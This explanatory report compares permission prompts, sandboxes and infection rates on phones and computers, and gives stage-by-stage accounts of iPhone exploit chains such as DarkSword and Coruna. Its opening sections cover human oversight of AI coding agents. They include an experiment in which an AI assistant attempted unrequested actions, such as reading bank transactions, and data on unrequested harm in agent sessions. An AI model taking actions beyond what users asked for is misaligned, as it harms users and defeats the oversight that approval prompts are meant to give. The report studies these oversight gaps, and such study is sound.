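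Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice danger in approval prompts. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, which never ran regardless of their answer.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been people who worked quickly and read less.

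Anthropic was studying its own product, and the result supported the new default it was announcing, auto mode. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or customer data at risk, which could have made them less careful than usual, but knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. An independent team might well find that people stop a different share of dangerous commands, but that share would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on these prompts.

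Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Also, an AI model graded the harm.

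Two independent surveys suggest that developers know they don't read every prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing defeated the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

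*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. It found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. For connecting to the internet or outside tools, 36 percent often did so, and for reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21 percent did.

Wu and colleagues also compared how closely the same developers reviewed an agent's code and its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference could be due to chance. Approving actions without close review leaves a gap in oversight even when developers review the code carefully, because a command can delete data or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the finished code.

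Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long each person had used agents. These figures give little reason to think that warning developers will make them read prompts, though awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness.

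Both surveys relied on self-reported behavior, and neither sample was representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast.

### Questions that people do refuse

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so a developer can compare it with what they wanted and reject it while losing little time.

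However, a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they spotted an attack, and a reasonable plan can still lead to a dangerous command later. The 39 percent figure shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but the other figures don't show the same for command prompts.

iPhone users also refuse a particular kind of request in large numbers. Since 2021, apps have had to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The dialog asks about one recognizable practice, and Apple doesn't let apps withhold features from people who refuse. Estimates of the refusal rate depend on which apps an analyst counts and on how they treat people who have turned off all such requests in the settings. Even a very high rate would be evidence about a privacy preference, though, and wouldn't show that people can recognize malware.

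The best contrary evidence comes from a study of 113 people who don't write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

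When the assistant asked about every action, participants blocked the seven excessive ones about 60 percent of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94 percent of the time. They were most suspicious of a public post announcing that the user was traveling, which only 21 percent approved. But 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

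Sixty percent is far better than the testers' 13.6 percent, but plain language may not account for all of the difference. Yan's participants had advantages that a developer in the middle of a project doesn't have. They had nothing to do except answer prompts, and they answered only 18. They had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data, which could have put them on guard.

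### When asking works

These results suggest that a prompt is most useful when people see it rarely, understand what they are agreeing to, and can refuse without losing much.

The case for asking rarely rests on the fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers and on the Android users who stopped reading permission lists. But asking less often isn't enough by itself. Even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. Yan's experiment also compared three ways of handling permissions, and the designs with fewer prompts did no better:

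| Design | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks about every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| An AI model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The groups were small, and people saw different prompts depending on their rules, so the figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people will think harder just because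 a system asks them less often.

A person can read every word of a prompt and still not know what approval allows. Android's "read phone state and identity" was accurate, but fewer than 5 percent of respondents correctly identified what it covered. A shell command is even harder to understand because its effect may depend on files and settings that the prompt doesn't show. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to each file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. People may check more carefully when they have specific details to review.

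People sometimes approve a request because refusing it would get in their way. On early Android, someone who disliked one permission had to give up the whole app. In the study by Cao and colleagues, participants explained a quarter of their approvals by saying the app probably wouldn't work otherwise. Their most common reason for refusing was that they could always grant the permission later. A developer who rejects an agent's command has to wait for another attempt or do the work themselves, so approving is usually the quickest way to continue.

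A designer can try to meet all three conditions, and a system picker avoids much of the problem by treating the user's choice of a file as permission. But an attacker can also meet them, with malware that asks for consent only once, in clear language, and gives a believable reason.

### Why a sandbox doesn't need a good answer

Whenever a photo editor tries to open a banking app's database, the kernel applies the same rule. The phone shows no prompt, so the owner doesn't have to understand the request and can't approve it out of fatigue or to save trouble.

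The engineer who writes the rule still has to understand the risk. Engineers make mistakes, as Apple did with the iOS address book, and a wrong rule affects every phone that uses it. But an engineer can take weeks over a decision, test it and correct it for everyone in an update, while a user at a prompt has a few seconds and usually wants to do something else.

A sandbox can also reduce the harm done by a wrong answer to a permission prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment. That is sensible if the isolation works, but a faulty sandbox gives people a reason to be careless.

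None of these studies measured infections. The Android researchers recorded how people answered requests, not whether the apps were malicious, and the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment never ran. A prompt that most people ignore might still reduce infections if a few careful people warn everyone else. Felt and colleagues raised this possibility after finding that a quarter of their interviewees had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

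Prompts might also prevent few infections even if everyone read them carefully, because neither the desktop photo editor nor an attacker who exploits a system flaw has to trigger one. Researchers therefore can't use people's answers to prompts to explain a difference in infection rates between phones and computers unless they also know how many infections began with a prompt.

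## Field measurements of infections on phones and computers

Researchers' estimates of the share of Android phones that are infected range from 0.0009 percent to 24 percent. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers looked in different places and counted different things. Their data date from 2012 to 2019, so they are a poor guide to infection rates today, but they can still help separate the effect of the sandbox from the effects of app stores and code signing.

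### Infections seen from the network

Malware that steals data has to send it somewhere, so a carrier can look for infections in its network traffic without examining any phones. Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *The Core of the Matter*, did this with traffic from a major US carrier on 21 days between April and June 2012. They recorded phones' requests to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into a server's address. They counted a phone as infected if it looked up one of 19 domains known to have served mobile malware directly, for example by receiving stolen data.

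Only 3,492 of about 380 million phones and tablets did so, or 0.0009 percent. But the researchers couldn't recognize a device from one day to the next, so they counted a phone that appeared on all 21 days 21 times. An average day had about 18 million devices. If the same 18 million appeared every day, and each of the 3,492 was a different device, the rate would be about 0.02 percent, which is 21 times higher but still very low.

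The method also missed malware that used domains nobody had yet identified. Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah later examined packet records and security logs from a large US carrier, which reveal more than domain lookups do. They found that security threats affected 0.17 percent of mobile devices, nearly 190 times Lever's figure.

Lever and colleagues also found that about 8.8 percent of iPhones and iPads contacted a server with a history of malicious use, compared with 8.2 percent of other mobile devices. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that iOS was safer. But the servers included ones used for phishing and for Zeus, a family of malware for desktop computers, so a phone could contact one without being infected. The figures are better evidence that iPhone and iPad users were exposed to online threats about as often as other mobile users. All ten families of mobile malware that the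 researchers found in the traffic ran on Android, though their list of known malware may have included little iPhone malware.

### Infections recorded on phones

In *The Company You Keep*, Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2013) used Carat, an app that helps people extend their battery life, to record which apps were running on 55,278 Android devices between March and October 2013. They counted a device as infected if one of its apps had the same name, version and signing certificate as known malware.

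The researchers checked the apps against separate lists of malware. They found 144 infected devices (0.26 percent) using McAfee's list and 154 (0.28 percent) using a list from a service called Mobile Sandbox. Only 13 devices were infected according to both lists, even though the two rates were similar.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as malware. Some scanners flagged a popular root access manager, which is dangerous if someone else installs it but not if the phone's owner wants it. Others made plain mistakes. Thirteen scanners flagged a malware removal tool from Google, apparently because real malware had copied its name.

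A looser definition of infection raised the rate more than a hundredfold. When Truong and colleagues counted every device that had an app signed with the same certificate as known malware, the rate was 30 percent using McAfee's malware list and 34 percent using Mobile Sandbox's. Most of these devices were probably not infected. One of the certificates belonged to a test key that anyone could use. 8,188 devices had an app signed with that key, but only 11 of them had an app that fully matched known malware.

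Security companies were publishing higher figures at the time. One claimed in a press release that 32.8 million Android devices were infected in 2012, which would have been about 4.3 percent of the total. Lookout, which sells phone security software, reported an infection rate of 2.61 percent among its users in June 2013, and more than half of that was adware, which shows intrusive ads.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) is by far the largest study. It used records from June to September 2019 from 12 million Android devices whose owners had a security company's scanner and had agreed to share data. The study counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, and 18.3 percent of devices had at least one such app during the four months.

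This category included malware and potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), such as adware, which are intrusive or deceptive but not clearly malicious. About 11 percent of devices had malware and about 11 percent had PUPs; some had both.

The study measured encounters rather than lasting infections. The scanner looked up an app on the company's servers before any warning to the owner, so the count includes apps that owners removed right after a warning. The count may also miss some harmful apps, because the researchers had antivirus results for only 13 percent of the app files and treated the rest as harmless.

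A single family could also change the totals considerably. The most common malware family, Necro, was on about 680,000 devices, equivalent to half of all devices with malware. The most common PUP family, on 577,000 devices, was a tool for hiding how an app's code works. Malware developers use such tools, but so do honest developers who don't want competitors to copy their code.

### How the definition changes the ratio

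Comparing infection rates on phones and computers requires samples with similar definitions and periods. Kotzias and colleagues found one reasonably close match for their Android data, an earlier study by Yen and colleagues of Windows computers at a large company over four months in 2014. The company's antivirus program detected malware or PUPs on 15 percent of those computers.

The researchers repeated their Android count with different thresholds for how many antivirus programs had to flag an app. Dividing each result by the 15 percent for Windows gives these ratios:

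| Antivirus programs that had to flag the app | Android devices affected | Windows computers affected | Android rate divided by Windows rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 24.3% | 15% | 1.62 |
| At least 4 | 18.3% | 15% | 1.22 |
| At least 14 | 10.0% | 15% | 0.67 |

Under the loosest of the three thresholds for calling a program unwanted, phones were 62 percent more likely than computers to have one, but under the strictest they were a third less likely. All three thresholds fall within the range that earlier research recommended, so the data don't show which kind of device was more likely to have an unwanted program.

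Phones' advantage seems much larger when only PUPs are compared. In *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero studied 3.9 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software and found PUPs on 54 percent of them, nearly five times the 11.1 percent on Android.

But the Windows data covered 19 months, from January 2013 to July 2014, and the Android data only four, so the Windows study had more time to find unwanted software on each device. If a completely different group of phones had encountered PUPs in every four-month period, the Android total after 19 months would have been 11.1 × 19 ÷ 4, or about 53 percent, which would have erased the difference. Many of the same phones would probably have encountered PUPs again, so the real total would have been lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the four-month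 figure.

The Windows figure was also a minimum, since it counted only PUPs with a valid digital signature. Slides by Kotzias and Caballero (2017) report that Google's Safe Browsing service showed three times as many warnings about PUPs as about malware, which also suggests that results depend heavily on whether PUPs are counted.

Kotzias and colleagues concluded from the four-month comparison that Android devices seemed no better protected against unwanted apps than company computers running Windows. That is a fair reading of the counts, but the samples were five years apart, and a company's technical staff may control what employees install, while most phone owners decide for themselves. Most importantly, the counts give the same weight to an app that shows too many advertisements and a program that copies all of its user's files.

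### The same sandbox with different app sources

Android apps run in the sandbox whether they come from Google Play or a website. If one source delivers more unwanted apps than another, the sandbox can't be the reason. For the Android installations whose source Kotzias and colleagues could trace, the differences were large:

| Source | Share of all installations | Share of the source's installations that were unwanted |
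|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Web downloads | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

An app installed from another store was about five times as likely to be unwanted as one installed from Google Play. People who use other stores may take more risks or look for different apps, which could explain part of the gap. But Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Google Play, while some others carried up to 19 times its risk. This suggests that a store's own checks matter a great deal.

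These are percentages of installations, so they don't show how many people who used only Google Play had an infected phone. Google Play delivered 67 percent of all unwanted installations because it was much larger than its rivals. App review kept many bad apps out, but enough got through that the sandbox was still necessary.

Code signing explains less of the difference on Android. Most Android developers sign their apps with certificates they made themselves, so a signature shows that an update comes from the same source as the original app but doesn't identify the developer. The public test key that complicated the 2013 count was still in use in 2019. About 1.8 million devices had an app signed with it, and about 255,000 unwanted app files carried its signature.

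Stricter signing also has limits, as Windows shows. The companies that issue Windows certificates check a publisher's identity, and Kotzias and colleagues note that malware rarely gets a valid signature. But every PUP counted in their 54 percent figure had a valid signature. Some publishers obtained certificates under slightly different company names or in the names of several people. Signing may discourage criminals who need to stay anonymous, but it did little to stop businesses that were willing to identify themselves.

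The two systems also differed in how one unwanted program led to another. On Windows, 21.2 million of the 40.1 million PUP downloads that the researchers traced came from a program by another PUP publisher. Much of this was paid distribution through pay-per-install networks. Advertisers paid these networks to spread their software, and the networks bundled it with free programs that people wanted. The networks paid the distributors of those free programs up to $2 per installation of the advertised software. They accounted for over a quarter of PUP installations on Windows.

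On Android, they accounted for at most 4 percent of unwanted installations. An ordinary Android app can't install another without the owner's approval. Since 2017, the owner has had to allow that app to install others and then approve each installation. Only apps with special system privileges can skip these steps, and some phone makers and carriers preinstall software with those privileges. Such software accounted for 6 percent of unwanted installations.

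This difference remains after accounting for store review and signing, because Android's limits on installing apps apply wherever an app came from. But those limits rely partly on prompts, and the sandbox may not explain all of the rest of the difference. Kotzias and colleagues found that pay-per-install services on Android also seemed to screen out abusive advertisers better than those on Windows had.

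### Rooted and jailbroken phones

Comparing infection rates on jailbroken and ordinary iPhones wouldn't isolate the effect of the sandbox, because a jailbreak weakens several protections together. It uses a vulnerability to remove Apple's restrictions, usually so that the owner can install software Apple doesn't allow. A jailbroken phone can run unsigned apps that nobody has reviewed, and some of them can reach outside the sandbox. People who jailbreak their phones also install more unusual software, which could itself raise their infection rate.

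Rooted Android phones are a slightly better comparison, because Android already lets people install apps from outside Google Play without rooting. According to Kotzias and colleagues, a study by Shen and colleagues measured five kinds of malware on 6 million rooted and unrooted Android devices in April 2015. Every rate in both groups was between 0.10 and 0.71 percent, so rooted phones were at most about seven times as likely as unrooted ones to have any one kind of malware.

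Because that comparison only counts infected phones, it also doesn't measure the sandbox's main effect, which is to limit what an installed app can do. Rooting a phone makes the malicious photo editor far more dangerous if the owner gives it root access, but doesn't by itself make the owner more likely to download it.

### iPhones and Macs

Apple makes both Macs and iPhones, and they use the same kernel, but Macs have long allowed apps from outside Apple's store. That difference became important in a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which wanted Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. In May 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, why the iPhone couldn't have several stores as the Mac did.

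According to Engadget's *Apple exec Craig Federighi calls the state of Mac malware 'not acceptable'* (2021), Federighi testified that the Mac had "a level of malware" that Apple didn't find acceptable. He predicted that iPhones would fare dramatically worse than Macs if they used the Mac's security methods. One reason he gave, TechSpot reports, was that iOS had more than ten times as many users as the Mac, which made iPhones a more tempting target.

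Federighi also gave numbers, which news outlets reported differently. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had found 130 types of Mac malware in a year, one of which had infected 300,000 computers. AppleInsider's *Craig Federighi blasts Mac security to prop up iOS App Store* reported that all 130 types together had infected at least 300,000. Neither version includes an infection rate or a matching count for iPhones.

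The testimony is useful because companies rarely criticize the security of their own products. However, Apple had a strong reason to do so here, because making the Mac look bad helped it defend the App Store and its exclusive control over iPhone apps.

Even if Macs did have far more malware, several differences could explain it. Signing is probably not the main one, because developers must sign Mac apps from outside the store too, at least on Macs with the default setting of Gatekeeper, Apple's check on downloaded software. Federighi confirmed this when he testified in a British case in January 2025, as recorded in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025). But those apps don't have to go through App Store review or run in a sandbox like the iPhone's, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

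Federighi's comparison with Android has a similar problem. Apfelpatient, an Apple news site, reports that he cited a Nokia study in which Android devices had 30 times as many malware infections. Both systems sandbox their apps, so if that figure is right, something other than the mere presence of a sandbox must explain most of the gap. The source of the apps is an obvious candidate.

The *Epic v Apple order* (2021) distinguished two meanings of security. Epic's expert defined it narrowly, as protection against apps that steal data or act without permission. Apple's expert also included privacy, reliability and trustworthiness. His examples included a tic-tac-toe game that asks for microphone access and a children's app that asks for a home address. Users may have given such apps full permission, so app review can catch problems that a sandbox isn't meant to stop.

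For the narrow meaning, the order lists four protections on iPhones: scanning for known malware, signing, sandboxing and app review. Only app review depends on the App Store. The order describes sandboxing as keeping an app from doing anything the user hasn't authorized, but a sandbox also blocks some actions the user would have authorized.

The court accepted that the store added something to the other three. MacStories quotes its finding of "little dispute" that completely unrestricted installation from outside the store would increase malware infections. The court also found that distributing apps centrally improved security even in the narrow sense. These findings are evidence about the store's value on a phone that already has a sandbox. They don't show how much the sandbox adds, because nobody asked the court to remove it.

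The European Union's Digital Markets Act has since changed one of these conditions on real iPhones by making Apple allow other ways to distribute apps. MLex reports that Federighi conceded in an Australian case that the sky hadn't fallen as a result, though he called the experience in the EU compromised. His concession carries some weight because it went against Apple's argument, but it doesn't measure infections.

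### What infected devices lost

An infected phone usually gives an attacker less than an infected computer, because the sandbox limits what malware can reach. The Necro malware, for example, was found in CamScanner, a popular document-scanning app whose developers said it had arrived in an outside company's advertising code. Like any code inside an app, Necro would have had CamScanner's permissions and access to the documents people scanned with it, but the sandbox should have kept it out of their banking apps.

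Some malware did escape the sandbox. Kotzias and colleagues found Triada, which takes deep control of the system, on 29,000 devices, and Agent Smith, which replaces apps such as WhatsApp with altered copies, on 16,000. Together these affected at most 45,000 devices, or about 2 percent of the 2.2 million with an unwanted app. Other families may have escaped too, so 2 percent isn't an estimate of how often the sandbox failed. Still, of the 20 most common families, most were potentially unwanted programs, and most of those made their money from advertising.

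Adware was the main nuisance on Windows as well. Of the 30 most widespread companies that paid to have unwanted programs installed, 18 distributed browser add-ons, which often changed people's search engine or inserted ads. The typical unwanted program was therefore fairly mild on both systems, but on Windows it could have taken all of its user's files at any time without exploiting a flaw, which it generally couldn't do on Android.

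### Why ransomware mainly strikes computers

Ransomware makes a device or its files unusable until the owner pays. In the 2019 Android data, 11 ransomware families appeared on about 31,000 devices, or roughly one in 400. Industry reports at the time showed a decline in ransomware after 2017.

The sandbox probably explains part of this, since ransomware on a phone normally can't reach other apps' private files. On a computer, ransomware can usually encrypt any file the user can change, including those in folders shared with colleagues.

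But the sandbox can't fully explain why ransomware remained uncommon on phones. In 2019, most Android phones didn't yet have scoped storage, so an app with the storage permission could still have encrypted the owner's photos and downloads. Ransomware can also lock the screen without touching any files.

Money probably explains much of the rest. An attacker who gets into one office computer may be able to reach the company's servers and demand a large sum to restore the whole business. A phone seldom gives access to so much, and many owners have copies of their photos online. In 2013, Lever and colleagues suggested that store moderation, phones' security design and the relatively limited opportunity infected phones gave criminals helped explain the low rate they found.

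The limited reach of phone apps may be one reason phones are less profitable to attack. If so, the sandbox reduces ransomware both by protecting files during an attack and by making criminals less likely to attack at all. Infection counts can't be used to separate these effects from the effect of company data being more valuable.

### Infections that nobody can see

Some people object that phones seem to have few infections only because outsiders can't inspect them. On a PC, security software can usually examine other programs and their files. On a phone, it has to run under the same sandbox restrictions as any other app. The rules that stop a photo editor from reading a banking app's database also stop a scanner from checking that database for signs of theft.

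Both large studies of Android phones identified malware from lists of apps, so they might have missed an attacker who broke in through a malicious message and never installed an app. Even less is known about iPhones. Carat ran on them too, but Truong and colleagues analyzed only the Android data.

The sandbox's ability to hide malware from scanners is a weaker explanation for the low rates of ordinary criminal infections. Android scanners found unwanted apps on 18.3 percent of devices, so the sandbox didn't hide everything. The two US carrier studies used network measurements, which don't require access to the phone, and still found low rates. Those studies could recognize only traffic that someone had already identified as suspicious, but malware that infects millions of phones is likely to attract attention eventually.

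Whether an infection gets noticed also depends on the attacker's aim. Ransomware has to show its victims a ransom demand, and adware has to show them advertisements, so neither could spread widely on iPhones without owners noticing. Spyware aimed at a few chosen people is designed to leave no such signs, and a sample of thousands or even millions of phones could easily miss it.

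## Case reports of phones that were compromised

Investigators examine individual phones, malicious websites and captured attack code, and find some of the spyware that surveys miss. Their reports can prove that an attack is possible and explain how it works, but they seldom show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar attacks went unnoticed.

Attackers mostly get around a phone's sandbox in one of two ways. They exploit flaws in the system to break it, or they leave it intact and persuade the owner to give a malicious app power over other apps.

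### The stages of an exploit chain

An attacker who wants a banking app's data without any help from the phone's owner usually starts with something the phone processes automatically, such as a web page or an image in a message. The process that handles this material runs in a sandbox, so one flaw is rarely enough. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, define an exploit chain as a series of vulnerabilities that leads from opening a web page to controlling the device. A full chain on an iPhone typically has four stages:

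1. A bug in the code that reads the page or image lets the attacker run instructions in that process, with only its limited access.
2. The attacker escapes the sandbox by exploiting another process that has more privileges.
3. A bug in the kernel gives the attacker control of the program that enforces every app's limits.
4. The attacker gets past checks that still work after the kernel has fallen, such as those that block unsigned code.

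FORCEDENTRY illustrates the first two stages. Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found this attack in 2021 while examining a Saudi activist's phone. It installed Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The attack arrived through iMessage as a file disguised as a GIF, which the phone processed before anyone opened it. Apple had built a strict sandbox for incoming messages, but the phone decoded this file in a different process outside that sandbox. Google's Project Zero found that the attackers used a bug in old image code to build a tiny computer out of logical operations. They then escaped the process's own sandbox through logic errors in Apple's software, without corrupting any more memory.

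Operation Triangulation, which the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its employees' iPhones in 2023, shows the later stages. It also began with an iMessage that the owner didn't have to open. The attackers used four flaws that Apple hadn't yet fixed, including one that relied on an undocumented hardware feature to bypass the kernel's memory protection. According to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*, the Russian government blamed the United States, and the US National Security Agency declined to comment.

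Neither attack showed a permission prompt, so more careful users would have been just as exposed.

### DarkSword, stage by stage

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) explains how DarkSword, one of the best-documented recent exploit chains, took over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. When someone opened a malicious page in Safari, a flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine let the page run the attacker's code in the process that displays web pages. Safari tightly restricts this process because it handles content from untrusted sources.

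The code then exploited a graphics bug to move into Safari's GPU process, which has more privileges but still can't reach most of the system. Next, it used a memory bug in the kernel to move into `mediaplaybackd`, a system service with broader permissions. From there, the attacker could exploit a second kernel bug to read or change memory throughout the phone.

DarkSword used six vulnerabilities in total, but it needed only five for any one phone, because it had two different ways into the browser for different versions of iOS. An older kit called Coruna contained 23 exploits, which together formed five full chains for iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists them by purpose, which makes it possible to compare the two:

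| Purpose | Exploits in Coruna | Vulnerabilities in DarkSword |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt memory in the browser | 5 | 2 |
| Get past pointer authentication, which detects altered memory addresses | 5 | 1 |
| Escape a sandbox | 2 | 2 |
| Take over the kernel | 6 | 1 |
| Get past the protection of the page tables | 5 | 0 |

Both of Coruna's sandbox escapes targeted iOS 16. On other iOS versions, the kernel exploits may have worked directly from the browser's process, though Google hadn't finished its analysis. If so, the number of stages an attack needs depends partly on how much of the kernel a confined process can reach.

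The last row has a zero because DarkSword's developers never had to defeat Apple's page-table protections. These protections, which include the Secure Page Table Monitor, stop an attacker from running unsigned programs even after a kernel takeover. The developers wrote every stage and the spyware itself in JavaScript, which Apple's own signed software ran.

DarkSword also supports the suspicion that Apple's monitors don't protect the sandbox's file rules. GHOSTBLADE, one of three spyware programs that attackers used DarkSword to install, copied WhatsApp and Telegram data, saved passwords, notes, health records and cryptocurrency wallets. Another, GHOSTSABER, could upload all the files of any app its operator chose. Code signing still worked in a narrow sense, but it didn't keep the bank's files private once the attacker controlled the kernel.

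These chains began in Safari and iMessage, so they provide little evidence about how well the container profile confines a malicious app like the photo editor.

### From chosen targets to ordinary visitors

For years, the publicly known iPhone exploit chains were mostly used against selected people, such as activists and officials. Coruna began the same way. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many Ukrainian websites and used it only against selected iPhone users in a particular area.

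By the end of 2025, criminals operating from China had put the same kit on a large number of fake finance websites. These sites attacked iPhone visitors regardless of their location. The spyware searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and had modules for stealing from at least 18 cryptocurrency apps.

iVerify, a company that sells phone security, estimated that Coruna had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop, which reported that researchers called it the first mass attack on iOS. Two of its exploits used vulnerabilities from Operation Triangulation, which Apple had fixed in 2023. An attack that once required flaws unknown to Apple had become a way to rob people who hadn't updated their phones.

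It is only partly clear how the kit reached so many groups. iVerify said in March 2026 that it had some evidence of a leaked US government framework. Smalley reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (2026) that someone stole Coruna from a defense contractor, and links it to a former executive who pleaded guilty to stealing and selling exploits.

DarkSword spread even faster. Google saw it in separate campaigns in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, starting in November 2025. Within a week of its public disclosure in March 2026, a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub (Help Net Security, *An Instagram ad was all it took*, 2026). Other groups could then use it without finding any flaws themselves. In July, the security company Censys found a Chinese-speaking group using the leaked kit on more than 100 web properties, most of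 them fake Amazon sign-in pages (The Hacker News, *Chinese Threat Actor Uses Leaked DarkSword Kit to Deploy GHOSTBLADE on iOS*, 2026).

Criminals also began delivering the kits through advertising. In one case, a version of DarkSword began infecting an iPhone when an Instagram ad loaded while its owner was scrolling. Parker (2026) points out in *Half-Click Attacks* that victims do nothing risky, since they only open an app or page that shows ads. Parker works for iVerify, which has a commercial interest in the threat, but the point holds for any exploit that starts automatically.

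Roshan and Stein followed a larger advertising operation, which they named MoldyRoost, from May to November 2026. They linked more than 480 domains to it and found that it targeted over 47 countries. Its software checked each visitor's version of iOS and chose from up to four exploit kits, including Coruna and DarkSword.

This history weakens the claim that sandboxes make serious attacks on phones rare. A sandbox makes the first working exploit chain hard to build, but copying it is easy. That difficulty therefore protects ordinary users only while few people have a copy, or after an update has fixed the flaws it uses.

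Updates stopped the known versions of both kits. Coruna didn't work on the latest iOS when Google described it, and iOS 26.3 included the last fixes for DarkSword. In late November 2026, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS*, 2026). An app maker would be unlikely to risk losing users this way if it thought the attacks were confined to a few activists.

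Updating may not remain enough. MoldyRoost's leaked code refers to a kit called GhostWave for phones patched against DarkSword, and to an exploit for iOS 26.3. The leak did not include the file for that exploit, so the reference shows that the attackers planned for newer phones, but not that they could break into them.

Besides the latest update, Lockdown Mode protected some iPhones from Coruna. This optional setting turns off many features to reduce the attack surface, and Coruna stopped its attack if the setting was on. Its developers may have wanted to avoid detection, or their exploits may not have worked in that mode.

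### How many iPhones were infected?

Many of the largest numbers in these reports measure exposure. DeadTag, an operation that sells web traffic, bought expired domains that thousands of websites still loaded code from. Those sites get an estimated 135 million visits a month, according to Help Net Security. But DeadTag redirected only some visitors, only some destinations contained an exploit kit, and the kit worked only on certain versions of iOS. The researchers didn't report how many phones the kit infected.

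Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote in November 2026 that attackers were hacking iPhones "on a massive scale". ID.nl's *WhatsApp gaat iOS-beveiligingsupdate verplichten* points out that neither Telegram nor WhatsApp gave a number of victims. Both companies can see signs of stolen accounts that outsiders can't, so their warnings deserve attention, but nobody can calculate an infection rate from them.

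iVerify did publish a rate. It found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' phones, and about three-quarters of its detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. The company said it had scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices but wouldn't give the exact number. People also chose to have their phones scanned, perhaps because something seemed wrong, so multiplying this rate by the number of iPhones in the world would be a mistake.

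An older iVerify result shows how much the detection rate depends on which phones are scanned. In December 2024, the company reported Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices it scanned, more than twice the later rate for all spyware. Yet its co-founder said 2026 was the year iPhone spyware "went mainstream". Both claims can be correct because the mix of users changed. Suzanne Smalley reports that many of the earlier users were prominent people with reasons to suspect spyware, and that the number of ordinary consumers using the scans later quadrupled.

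The true number of compromised phones could also be higher than investigators can detect. GHOSTBLADE deleted crash reports that might have revealed it. Restarting or updating a phone can remove DarkSword along with the evidence, so an owner who updates an infected phone may never learn that it was compromised.

### Malware that uses an accessibility service

Android banking malware often leaves the sandbox intact. For example, a photo editor installed from a website might ask the user to switch on its accessibility service. Android offers these services for people who have difficulty seeing or touching the screen. It lets the services read the text in every app and press buttons for the user, because tools such as screen readers need to do both.

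Once the owner switches it on, the editor can read balances and security codes that the bank's app displays and press the buttons that send a payment. It can also press "Allow" when Android shows another permission prompt, so one mistake by the owner can give the malware many more permissions.

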